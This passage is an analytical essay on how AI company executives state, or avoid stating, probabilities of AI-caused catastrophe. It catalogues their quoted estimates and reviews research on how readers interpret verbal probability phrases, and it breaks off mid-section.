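# Strategic vagueness in AI executives' stated probabilities of catastrophe

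## What a stated probability of catastrophe is, and how it can be vague

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 others had signed it. The statement contained no probability, and interviewers have since tried to get one from the signatories.

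On 30 July 2026, a reporter for the celebrity news site TMZ asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on Capitol Hill in Washington for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman said the odds were "very low". According to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026), he would not give a number or a range when the reporter pressed for something more definite, and joked that anyone with an exact figure for doomsday must be better at statistics, or at predicting the future.

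Altman's answer carries some information, since nobody who thought extinction more likely than not could honestly give it. But "very low" fits both one chance in fifty and one in a million, which differ by a factor of 20,000. No later event could prove the answer wrong either, because improbable things sometimes happen.

### Probabilities for something that can happen only once

Many familiar probabilities come from counting. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could check the figure, as the Cosmos Institute notes in *Not Even Wrong*. No such records exist for human extinction, which has never happened and can happen only once.

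A probability of catastrophe is a degree of belief, or how confident a particular person is that the event will happen. Philosophers have long explained degrees of belief through betting. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person believes in an event to degree *p* if *p* is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. AISafety.info, a volunteer project that explains AI risk to newcomers, uses a sporting comparison in *What is "p(doom)"?*. A fan who gives a team a 20% chance might bet against it at odds of 4 to 1, even if the two sides have never met. Neither the fan nor someone who gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe needs a formal model or past results.

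Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for an event that nobody could verify. One solution is to define the degree of belief as the price a person *regards* as fair for the bet, whether or not anyone ever places it.

Stating a number still commits the speaker, chiefly to consistency. Someone who gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance has to give extinction by 2050 at least 10%. Betting shows why, though the example needs a smaller disaster, since nobody could collect on a bet on extinction. Suppose an executive would buy or sell a bet that pays £1 if AI kills a million people by 2036 for 10p, and the same bet with a 2050 deadline for 5p. An opponent can sell the executive the 2036 bet and buy the 2050 bet, gaining 5p. If the disaster comes by 2036, the payouts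 cancel. If it comes between 2036 and 2050, only the opponent collects. The executive loses money whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Frank Ramsey, who worked out much of this theory in the 1920s, observed that every decision is in a sense a bet. Listeners can therefore also ask whether an executive who says 25% runs the company the way someone who believed that number would. That question is much harder to ask of an executive who says "very low".

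### p(doom)

Interviewers ask for a person's p(doom), the stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, which usually means human extinction or some comparably permanent loss. The name is modelled on the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. It began as an in-joke among rationalists, an online community interested in better reasoning, and was probably first used in a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the forum LessWrong. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned of the technology's dangers. It reached the general public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a post that drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, publicly backed its warning, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction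 debate breaks containment* (2026).

### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast includes an event, a period, a probability, and the conditions the forecaster assumes. "A 70% chance of rain in London tomorrow" needs no conditions because nobody's decisions will affect the rain. Forecasts about AI usually do need them, because people's decisions can affect the outcome.

A speaker can leave any of these parts vague and be exact about the others. The table breaks four answers into these parts. Altman's is the one from Capitol Hill. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave hers to *Fortune*, as reported by Royle (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his to Axios. Hubinger is a researcher and was giving a personal view in a post quoted by Harford (2026) in *The problem with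 P(doom)*.

| Speaker | Event | Period | Conditions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, July 2026 | AI wipes out humanity (the reporter's wording) | not stated | not stated | "very low" |
| Ibrahim, August 2026 | AI wipes out humanity (*Fortune*'s wording) | not stated | not stated | "not zero" |
| Amodei, September 2025 | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | 25% |
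| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | the next decade | not stated | above 10% |

Amodei gives an exact number for a vaguely defined event. "Really, really badly" could include extinction, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or an engineered pandemic that most people survive, and the probability should change depending on which of these outcomes count. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, gave very different estimates for two outcomes in 2023. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI at about 50%, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20%.

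People can also seem to disagree about what will happen because they define doom differently. A commenter on King's essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) imagined two people who both expect AI to take control away from humans without killing them. Alice counts loss of control as doom and reports 90%. Bob counts only extinction and reports 5%. Alice concludes that Bob thinks loss of control is unlikely, but Bob gives it a 95% probability and considers it an acceptable tradeoff.

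The period matters as much, and speakers omit it more often. King found people using p(doom) for the chance that AI kills everyone within periods ranging from five to ten years to 80 to 200 years. A constant risk of 10% per decade would add up to about 65% over a century, while a risk of 10% over a century is about 1% per decade. News stories often set Hubinger's figure beside Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%, as though the two roughly agreed. But Royle gives Hinton's period as three decades. Spread evenly, that is about 3.5% to 7% per decade, well below Hubinger's "above 10%".

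A stated probability of catastrophe can also be vague about its conditions. Some people state the probability *given* that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work), or given superintelligence, which would far exceed them. Others include the chance that nobody builds either. A speaker might think superintelligence would carry a 50% risk of extinction, give it a 20% chance of arriving in the period, and see no other way for AI to kill everyone. That speaker can truthfully say 50% (given superintelligence) or 10% (overall). The probability also depends on policy. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Stop talking about p(doom)* pointed out that the risk under effective global regulation might be a lot lower than the risk if nobody acts, and complained that a bare p(doom) makes the danger look like a constant of nature.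 This matters when an executive states the probability, because the executive also makes some of the decisions on which it depends.

Even an exact probability can leave some doubt about what it measures. In 2024 Hinton gave two probabilities, more than 50% as an independent impression and 10% to 20% after taking other people's opinions into account. An interviewer who got only one of them would not know whether it took those opinions into account.

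### Forms of vagueness

Executives' answers are vague in a handful of recognisable ways, often more than one at a time.

An executive can state a probability vaguely by giving a wide range. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives Amodei's estimate of a catastrophic outcome as 10% to 25%. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, has said 5% to 50%, a tenfold range. A range is still the most informative of the vague forms, since it rules out values above and below it. But readers can't tell from the range alone whether the speaker is that uncertain or whether the two ends refer to different definitions of doom.

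A lower-bound phrase excludes only values at or below some point. Hubinger's "above 10%" excludes many estimates. Ibrahim's "not zero" excludes only 0%, which hardly anyone defends, although the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave that figure in 2024. Someone can say "not zero" whether they believe the probability is one in a billion or 99%.

Other verbal expressions, such as "very low" and "I'm optimistic", suggest a rough range of probabilities without giving its limits. AISafety.info says that "I'm optimistic" may mean a p(doom) below 1% to one person and below 20% to another. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about p(doom) by claiming to be an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant 0%, Khan replied, "No, no, more like 15%", which was probably higher than most listeners would have guessed. Comparisons can be similarly vague.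 Axios reports that Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, has called p(doom) "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which helps only a listener who knows what probability LeCun gives to nuclear war.

An undefined event is harder to notice, because the number attached to it can look precise. Amodei's 25% looks like the boldest of the three executives' answers in the table, and in one respect it is, but it also leaves the most room to argue later about whether the event happened.

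A refusal gives no probability. Altman refused only in part, offering a phrase but declining to give a number. A speaker can refuse and still take the danger seriously, as the 2023 statement showed, and can give a somewhat persuasive reason for refusing.

### Strategic vagueness, honest imprecision and lying

Ibrahim gave Royle such a reason: "Anything beyond that is just me guessing". This is a claim of honest imprecision, or vagueness that matches the speaker's real lack of a sharper belief, and there is a respectable case for it. The betting analysis assumes that each person has exactly one fair price, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this may fail, because people may refuse to bet or may find a range of prices acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, identify only three ways a forecaster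 can try to convince a sceptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, and subjective judgment. Human extinction by AI has no past cases, and no theory yields an agreed number for it, so only judgment is left. Hinton, who has offered several estimates, told CNN that anyone who makes one is "really just making a wild guess". Someone who announced 12.5% on that basis would be claiming more precision than their belief has.

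Strategic vagueness is stating a belief less precisely than one could because precision would harm one's interests. Suppose an executive's confidence in catastrophe lies somewhere between 2% and 30%. Saying "between 2% and 30%" would be vague but honest. If the executive instead says "not zero" because a headline with 30% in it would alarm investors, the statement is still true, but the vagueness is strategic. Saying "under 1%" would be a lie. Lower-bound phrases such as "not zero" appeal to speakers partly because they make it hard to be caught lying. Almost everybody believes the probability is not zero, so almost nobody lies by saying so.

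A listener therefore can't tell from the words alone which kind of vagueness they have heard. Vagueness is strategic only if the speaker holds a sharper belief and withholds it because of the consequences of stating it, and a transcript doesn't reveal either condition. Motives can also be mixed, as when an executive is unsure of the probability and also relieved not to have to name a figure.

### What it would take to check

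A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. The best-known example, the Brier score, comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

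The formula needs a number, a well-defined event and a date by which to check whether the event happened. Altman's answer has no number, Amodei's has no clear event, and neither has a date. Hubinger's comes closest, but no wording can make a prediction of everyone's death easy to check. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years studying expert predictions, recommends tying a forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford remarks that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the prediction is that everyone will die. Executives could state probabilities for lesser disasters, which are easier to check because people would survive to count the losses.

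On Capitol Hill, Altman acknowledged that AI might wipe out humanity, but he said nothing specific enough for anyone to check in 2030 or 2040. He may have had nothing more exact to say. Vagueness may also let executives acknowledge the risk without making a claim that others can later check. It is unclear how someone outside the company could tell this from honest doubt.

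## What the leaders of AI companies have said

Executives have answered questions about AI catastrophe on podcasts, at conferences and in posts on X. Most people see these answers secondhand, as a number in a list or a few words in a headline. These versions are often wrong, sometimes by enough to change the answer. Anyone judging whether an executive was vague should first check the original statement, because whoever reported it may have introduced the vagueness.

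### Keeping a record

Executives' estimates are best taken from a recording or, failing that, a full transcript, as Amodei's latest estimate shows. In June 2026 Bloomberg Originals published two films by the interviewer Emily Chang: a 47-minute documentary, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), and a week later a 70-minute interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). According to a summary of the interview on the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, Amodei estimates a "10-25% chance of civilizational collapse" at 1 hour, 5 minutes and 49 seconds. Because the wording is the summary's, it is good evidence that he gave the range but weaker evidence that he used the word "collapse". The phrase is best treated as a paraphrase unless he says it at that point in Bloomberg's recording.

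*Dario Amodei's full picture*, a newsletter post from The AI Corner, prints a passage from the documentary in which a 25% chance of a crash would keep people off an aeroplane, followed by "That's right. 25% is too high." The post doesn't identify who is speaking. "That's right" sounds like one person agreeing with another, so Chang may have supplied both the aeroplane and the 25%, and Amodei may only have agreed that such a risk would be too high. Someone who read only the newsletter would probably record 25% as a new estimate by Amodei.

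An executive's estimate should be reported with the question that prompted it. At a conference in Washington on 17 September 2025, Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked Amodei for his p(doom) number. Axios' *Amodei on AI* explains the term as the probability that AI "destroys humanity". Amodei replied that he hated the term, and gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than the one VandeHei had asked about. Altman's "very low" doesn't specify an outcome at all, so readers need the question from TMZ's reporter to know what he was estimating.

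The copy of Hubinger's post about extinction in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) is timestamped 1:27 am on 9 September 2026. It was still Tuesday the 8th in California, and some reports use that date. The one-day difference does not matter for a ten-year forecast, but lists of p(doom) values contain much larger errors.

The next step is to code each statement, with a column for each of the four parts of a forecast. The speaker's own words take priority. If the speaker left out the event but answered a question that named one, the coder can fill the gap from the question and add a note saying so. Anything else stays blank. Leaving blanks is hard because a listener usually has a fair idea of what the speaker meant and will be tempted to write "extinction" or "this century" where the speaker specified nothing. It also helps to record the type of source (a recording, a press quotation or somebody's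 summary) as a guide to its quality, and to keep verbal estimates in words.

### How lists go wrong

Several websites list p(doom) values in a format that requires a number for each name. On one popular list, Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, both have ">0%". Altman's entry is based on an October 2025 video interview in which he called the risk "big enough to take seriously", and Hassabis's on a February 2024 podcast in which he called it non-zero and "worth researching really carefully". The list includes these phrases only in its notes. In ordinary speech, calling a risk big enough to take seriously rules out one in a billion, but ">0%" does not. Using the same symbol for both men also makes two different remarks look like the same estimate.

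The list gives Amodei's estimate as 10–25%, dated 17 September 2025, with a link to a report of the Washington conference. But he said 25% that day, and the range dates from 2023. A reader checking whether Amodei has changed his mind will see a single estimate instead of two separate ones.

The list gives "c. 5–50%", dated May 2025, for Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist. The figure comes from a written interview on LessWrong from May 2011, when DeepMind was less than a year old. May 2025 is when an editor last retrieved the page. Legg answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" about the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His answer was more complete than most because it specified an event, a period and a condition, but the list omits all three. It also presents a guess from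 2011 as a senior executive's recent view.

Numbers are also easy to credit to the wrong person. In the transcript of a June 2025 conversation with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, the podcaster Lex Fridman says "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%", and Pichai gives no number of his own.

Journalists also merge catastrophe with extinction. Royle gave Hinton's odds of human extinction, then reported Amodei's 25% chance that the future will go "really, really badly", adding "i.e., our existence" in brackets after "the future". Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, put Musk's p(doom) at 10% to 20% and described Amodei's 10% to 25% as "slightly higher". This comparison holds only if the two men mean the same thing by doom. Amodei has said that his range includes misuse and conflict between people as well as AI going wrong by itself, so he could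 think extinction less likely than Musk does and still report the larger number.

### The statements in order

In the table, "(question)" marks an event that the interviewer named and the speaker didn't. Hubinger is a researcher, and is there for comparison.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Words | Event | Period | Conditions | Form of vagueness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Legg, written interview | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | human extinction | within a year of human-level AI | someone builds human-level AI | wide range |
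| June 2015 | Altman, Airbnb conference | "probably, most likely, sort of" | "the end of the world" | not stated | not stated | verbal expression |
| October 2023 | Amodei, podcast | between 10% and 25% | things go "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | not stated | not stated | range, loose event |
| February 2024 | Hassabis, podcast | "non-zero" | doom (question) | not stated | not stated | lower-bound phrase |
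| March 2024 | Musk, Abundance Summit | "10% or 20% or something like that" | AI ends humanity | not stated | not stated | range |
| October 2024 | Musk, Riyadh conference | 10% to 20% | AI "goes bad" | not stated | not stated | range, undefined event |
| June 2025 | Pichai, podcast | "actually pretty high" | doom (question) | not stated | before people respond to the danger | verbal expression |
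| July 2025 | Mann, podcast | between 0 and 10% | an existential or extremely bad outcome | not stated | not stated | range that starts at zero |
| July 2025 | Hassabis, podcast | "definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | doom (question) | not stated | not stated | lower-bound phrase |
| September 2025 | Amodei, Washington conference | "25%" | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated | undefined event |
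| October 2025 | Altman, video interview | "big enough to take seriously" | doom (question) | not stated | not stated | verbal expression |
| June 2026 | Amodei, Bloomberg interview | 10–25% (a summary) | "civilizational collapse" (a summary) | not stated | not stated | range |
| July 2026 | Altman, Capitol Hill | "very low" | AI wipes out humanity (question) | not stated | not stated | verbal expression, refusal |
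| August 2026 | Ibrahim, magazine interview | "It's not zero" | AI wipes out humanity (question) | not stated | not stated | lower-bound phrase |
| September 2026 | Hubinger, post on X | ">10%" | AI kills all humans | "the next decade" | not stated | lower-bound phrase |
| September 2026 | Amodei, public statement | "greatly reduce the risk" | "something goes seriously wrong" | not stated | a slowdown buys time for safety work | no starting probability |
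| September 2026 | Altman, post on X | "could go very badly" | humans lose control of AI, or a few people gain too much power | not stated | not stated | no probability |

Altman's answers range from one end of the scale to the other, but none includes a number. In 2015, when he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist, he followed his remark about the end of the world by predicting that there would be great companies in the meantime. The remark was at least partly a joke, and it would be unfair to code it as a forecast above 50%. In January 2023, as OpenAI's chief executive, he told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", which describes an outcome but not its probability. His two most recent phrases are compatible, since a 1% chance of extinction could be both "very low" and "big enough to take seriously".

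Hassabis has hardly changed his answer. In July 2025 he told Fridman that he had no p(doom) number because a number would imply precision that wasn't there. He called the risk "probably non-negligible", which goes a little further than his "non-zero" of 2024, but he didn't say how small a risk would have to be to count as negligible. His colleague Ibrahim gave much the same answer and reason a year later. She also told Royle that it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". None of the Google DeepMind leaders in the table has put a percentage on the danger since 2011.

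Pichai called himself optimistic about p(doom) but also called the underlying risk "actually pretty high". The two statements are consistent because he expects people to respond to the danger. If it became great enough, he argued, all of humanity would have a reason to work against it. He was describing two probabilities, a high one if nobody acts and a lower one after people have acted, and he did not give a number for either.

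Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given the same probability range for different outcomes. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Hinton that AI had about a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. By October he was giving the same range for the possibility that AI "goes bad", which is a much broader category. Axios reported that in July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said AI would most likely be good and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Reports of his estimate tend to omit the lower figure. On 9 September 2026 Axios wrote that he had put the risk "as high as 20%" and, in another article, "around 20%".

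Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a range of 0 to 10%, the only one in the table that starts at zero. The range is still informative because it excludes probabilities above 10%. Amodei, another co-founder, gave a range that starts at 10%, so the two overlap only at that figure. They may disagree about the risk, or Mann, who was talking about an existential or "extremely bad" outcome, may have had a narrower event in mind. Neither man defined his event clearly enough to tell.

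The popular list has no entry for Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In 2017 Zuckerberg called people who drum up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", but he gave no probability. Absence from the list is weak evidence about an executive's willingness to answer, because interviewers tend to put the question to people who have already talked about extinction. A chief executive who never raises the subject may seldom be asked.

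### Whether Amodei's estimate has moved

Amodei has given a numerical estimate of the risk in three different years. On the investor Logan Bartlett's podcast in October 2023, he gave a chance of between 10% and 25% that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of human civilisation. The estimate combined several dangers, including a failure of the AI system itself, misuse by people or nations, and conflict provoked by the technology. He gave the remaining 75% to 90% to everything going fine.

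In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" and a "75% chance that things go really, really well". These add up to 100%, leaving no probability for a future that goes moderately well, or well for some people and badly for others. Either he counts these mixed outcomes as one of the two extremes or he was speaking loosely. In June 2026, if the summary of the Bloomberg interview is right, he again gave 10–25%, this time for the collapse of civilisation.

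Most likely his estimate had not changed and he quoted the top of his usual range in 2025. The 75% he gave the good outcome in the same answer supports this, since it is the bottom of the 75% to 90% he gave in 2023. Axios wrote at the time that he had already given 25% on the record, which may be the same range without its lower end. In the summary of the June 2026 interview, he also *reaffirms* 10–25%, though the summariser may have chosen that word without checking what he said before.

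But Amodei's estimate may really have risen. Someone who spreads their confidence evenly between 10% and 25% would give about 17.5% if asked for one number, so a flat 25% would be an increase of more than 40%. If so, his estimate fell when he returned to 10–25% in 2026. It would be a little odd for him to have grown less worried by June and then to tell an interviewer in September "We need to slow down", as he did in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), but it's possible, because for many people even a 10% risk would justify slowing down.

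The two estimates may also differ because they describe different events. A future can go really, really badly without civilisation collapsing, for instance under a lasting dictatorship that keeps society running. The broader event should have the higher probability, so he could have given 25% for a future that goes really, really badly and 10–25% for the collapse of civilisation without changing his mind.

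In the published exchanges from 2025, nobody asks Amodei why he went from saying 10–25% to saying 25%. His answer could have settled much of this. He may not attach much weight to the difference. In the Bloomberg interview, Chang asked whether he still expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. He replied that he had only ever offered the figure as "an order of magnitude for how crazy things could be", and complained that people cut his statements down to three seconds. If he treats his probability of catastrophe the same way, 25% and 10–25% are the same rough answer, and the change does not indicate a trend.

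According to the summary of the interview, Amodei argued that Anthropic's work lowers the probability of collapse more than it raises it. The probability would presumably be higher without Anthropic, but he doesn't appear to have estimated it. A listener would need that estimate to judge how much good he thinks his company does.

### A forecast with an event and a period

Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote when he resigned on 8 September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. He was accusing them of strategic vagueness, but he named no executive and quoted no private remark in the post, so nobody can yet compare the accusation with the statements in the table.

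Hubinger agreed in his reply that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." His estimate is for human extinction by September 2036. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which excerpts a BBC report, says that he called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about AI that improves itself. He did not explain how it would kill people.

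Hubinger's post still gave no upper limit, so his estimate could be 11% or 80%. He also didn't say whether he was assuming that companies carry on as they are or allowing for governments to step in. His "it" is slightly ambiguous too, because he had just written only that AI *could* kill all humans. Most reports took the figure as the chance that AI will.

Even so, Hubinger's estimate is much easier to work with than Amodei's 25%. If Amodei meant the next ten years, and everyone dies in at least two fifths of his really bad futures, his estimate implies an extinction risk of 10% or more, in line with Hubinger's. If he meant the next hundred years at a constant risk, 25% comes to about 2.8% per decade for all the bad outcomes, including extinction. The two men may agree, or Hubinger's estimate may be several times higher than Amodei's.

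News reports copied Hubinger's forecast carelessly, even though it named an event and a period. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "more than 10%" to "10%" in its headline and added that the risk applied "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from the post. Axios weakened the figure to a "non-zero chance". *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon in its headline and replaced "the next decade" with Coxon's "end of the decade", although the article attributes the estimate correctly. Fitting a 10% risk into the time left before the end of 2030, instead of into a decade, more than doubles the risk in each year.

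Some of Hubinger's peers were alarmed but, unlike him, did not give a probability. Jason Wolfe, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that he didn't know what his probabilities were "on literal extinction", in a post that also called the pace of development "frankly terrifying". He was hardly trying to reassure anyone, so an executive who says that they don't know may not be trying to either.

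### What chief executives said next

Altman spoke to Shontell on 11 September, three days after Hubinger's post. He told her that no gamble with humanity is OK and that he would be willing to defy his investors if he had to pause or stop AI development. Shontell reported old p(doom) figures for Musk and Amodei, and none for Altman. His remark about gambling concerns how much risk would be acceptable and doesn't give his estimate of the risk. It is also slightly at odds with his answer in July, since a "very low" chance of extinction is still a gamble.

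A few days later Altman described two ways in which AI progress "could go very badly": humans could lose control of AI, or AI could concentrate enormous power in one person, company or country (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). The wording is close to Amodei's "really, really badly" of the year before, but Amodei had given a number without clearly defining the event, whereas Altman described two fairly clear events and gave no number. His "very low" from July can't be applied to either event, because it answered a question about humanity being wiped out, and both could happen with everybody still alive.

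Amodei, too, was calling for a slowdown. In a statement that opens PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he said an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if companies spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). He gave no probability for the risk with or without the slowdown, so "greatly reduce" could mean halving a risk of 25% or cutting a risk of 10% to 1%. "Something goes seriously wrong" is also his fourth description of the event, and probably the broadest. The next day CBS News headlined its interview with his complaint that "For too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. Neither statement contains a number, though he had given one before most of his rivals said anything so definite.

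According to Zeteo, Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that week that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. But he no longer speaks for a company. The figures that journalists cited for chief executives that week were older, mostly from Amodei and Musk. The reports of Altman's and Amodei's statements contain no new probability from either man, when the public was paying the most attention to the question.

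### Who gives numbers

Among the executives in the table, Amodei, Mann and Musk give numbers, and Legg gave two in 2011. Altman, Hassabis, Ibrahim and Pichai use phrases. The split partly follows company lines, since both Anthropic executives give numbers and all the Google executives use phrases, apart from Legg's 2011 answer. The group is too small to conclude much from this, especially as a list of p(doom) values is more likely to include people who give one.

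Amodei has changed the form of his estimate most visibly, from a range to a single number, back to a range, and then, in September 2026, to a comparison without a number. Altman has alternated between phrases with conflicting implications. Hassabis has barely changed his position that the risk is "non-zero", which is the easiest to hold because almost nothing that happens could force him to give it up.

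Despite these differences, no executive in the table has attached a calendar date to a probability of catastrophe. Without a date, Musk's range is as hard to check as Altman's phrase. Legg came closest by giving a probability of extinction within a year of human-level AI, but people could argue for a long time about when that year began.

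## How listeners turn phrases and ranges into numbers

Most of the executives' answers contain no number, so listeners have to supply one. A legislator who hears that the odds of extinction are "very low" might think of the odds of dying in a plane crash or of rolling a six, which would justify very different laws. Psychologists have studied how people turn such phrases into numbers for decades, mostly with phrases from medicine, intelligence reports and climate science. Their experiments give a fair idea of how people interpret "very low" but are less help with "not zero".

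### A serious possibility

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies concluded in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The answer jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean considerably lower odds.

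Kent then asked the other members of the board what odds they had had in mind. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20. They had all approved the sentence, though some thought an attack four times as likely as others did. Kent found this more worrying than the chairman's misreading, because it meant that the authors had failed to communicate even with each other. The follow-up estimate, *NIE 29 1* (1951), still repeated the phrase word for word.

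Kent later tried to fix the meanings of such phrases with a table of odds, but his remarks on the word "possible" are more useful for reading executives' answers. He wanted analysts to reserve the word for important events that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds they couldn't narrow any further. In a ten-horse race, it is possible that any horse will win, "even the one with three legs". But he conceded that in ordinary speech "possible" means a lowish probability, "anywhere below 40 or 30 or 20 percent".

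"Not zero" has the same two uses. Ibrahim told her interviewer that anything beyond "not zero" would be guessing, which is close to the use Kent recommended. But many readers will have taken her to mean the risk is small.

Kent also objected to modifiers, as in "distinctly possible", because they let a writer hint at odds that the evidence couldn't support. Hassabis's "definitely non-zero" has the same problem, because a listener could easily take "definitely" to mean that the risk is bigger, when it only expresses his certainty that there is one.

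### How much readers differ

Kent had questioned only his colleagues. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian, to read eight sentences from US intelligence reports. One was a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability they thought the writers had in mind.

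US intelligence agencies have an official range for each phrase, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". The researchers measured how far each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone answered 1–15% for "very unlikely", the two ranges would share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of about 53%. The average overlap was 32% for participants who saw only the words and 66% for those who saw the official range in brackets after each phrase. A link to a table of definitions raised the average only to 39%, and fewer than half of the participants who had the link clicked on it.

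People disagreed more about the meaning of phrases for improbable events than about phrases for probable ones. The standard deviation of their best estimates was about 21 percentage points for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely", compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". When executives describe the risk of extinction in words, they usually choose phrases for improbable events, which readers disagree about most.

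Readers also tend to take a phrase as less extreme than its author meant. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 people at an American university to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probabilities its authors intended. When the sentences contained no numbers, the median estimate was 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". About half of these readers gave "very unlikely" a range entirely above the IPCC's 10% limit. When the sentences included numerical ranges, the medians fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely".

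To get enough sentences with "unlikely", the researchers reworded some that originally said "likely", which produced double negatives such as "It is unlikely that there has not been significant anthropogenic warming". A reader who lost track of the negatives might have given a high number by mistake. But one of the "very unlikely" sentences, about an abrupt change in ocean circulation, had no second negative, and the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase, so the double negatives are probably not the main explanation for the high numbers.

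People outside the United States show this tendency too. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the exercise with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that the study drew almost 11,000 valid responses and that readers in every sample placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Fordham Now reported that most people took "very likely", which the IPCC defines as more than 90%, to mean around 70%.

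The scale may partly explain the high averages. A participant who thinks a phrase means 3% can err upward by as much as 97 points but downward by only 3, so careless answers push the average up. This can't be the whole explanation, because the medians were high too, and a few wild answers affect a median less than an average.

Medical research gives similar figures. A review of studies on health risks, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, found that people on average took "rare" to mean 10%. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, describes one health authority's recommended scale, on which only a risk below 0.01% counts as "low". Students and doctors put "low risk" at 5% to 10%, at least 500 times as high. If Altman used "very low" the way the health authority would, most of his listeners probably overestimated the risk he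 had in mind.

### Phrases that point towards an event or away from it

Phrases with the same numerical meaning can leave different impressions. "There is a small chance of rain" draws attention to the possibility of rain, while "rain is unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it will stay dry. The psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun call this property directionality, and they call the first kind of phrase positive and the second negative.

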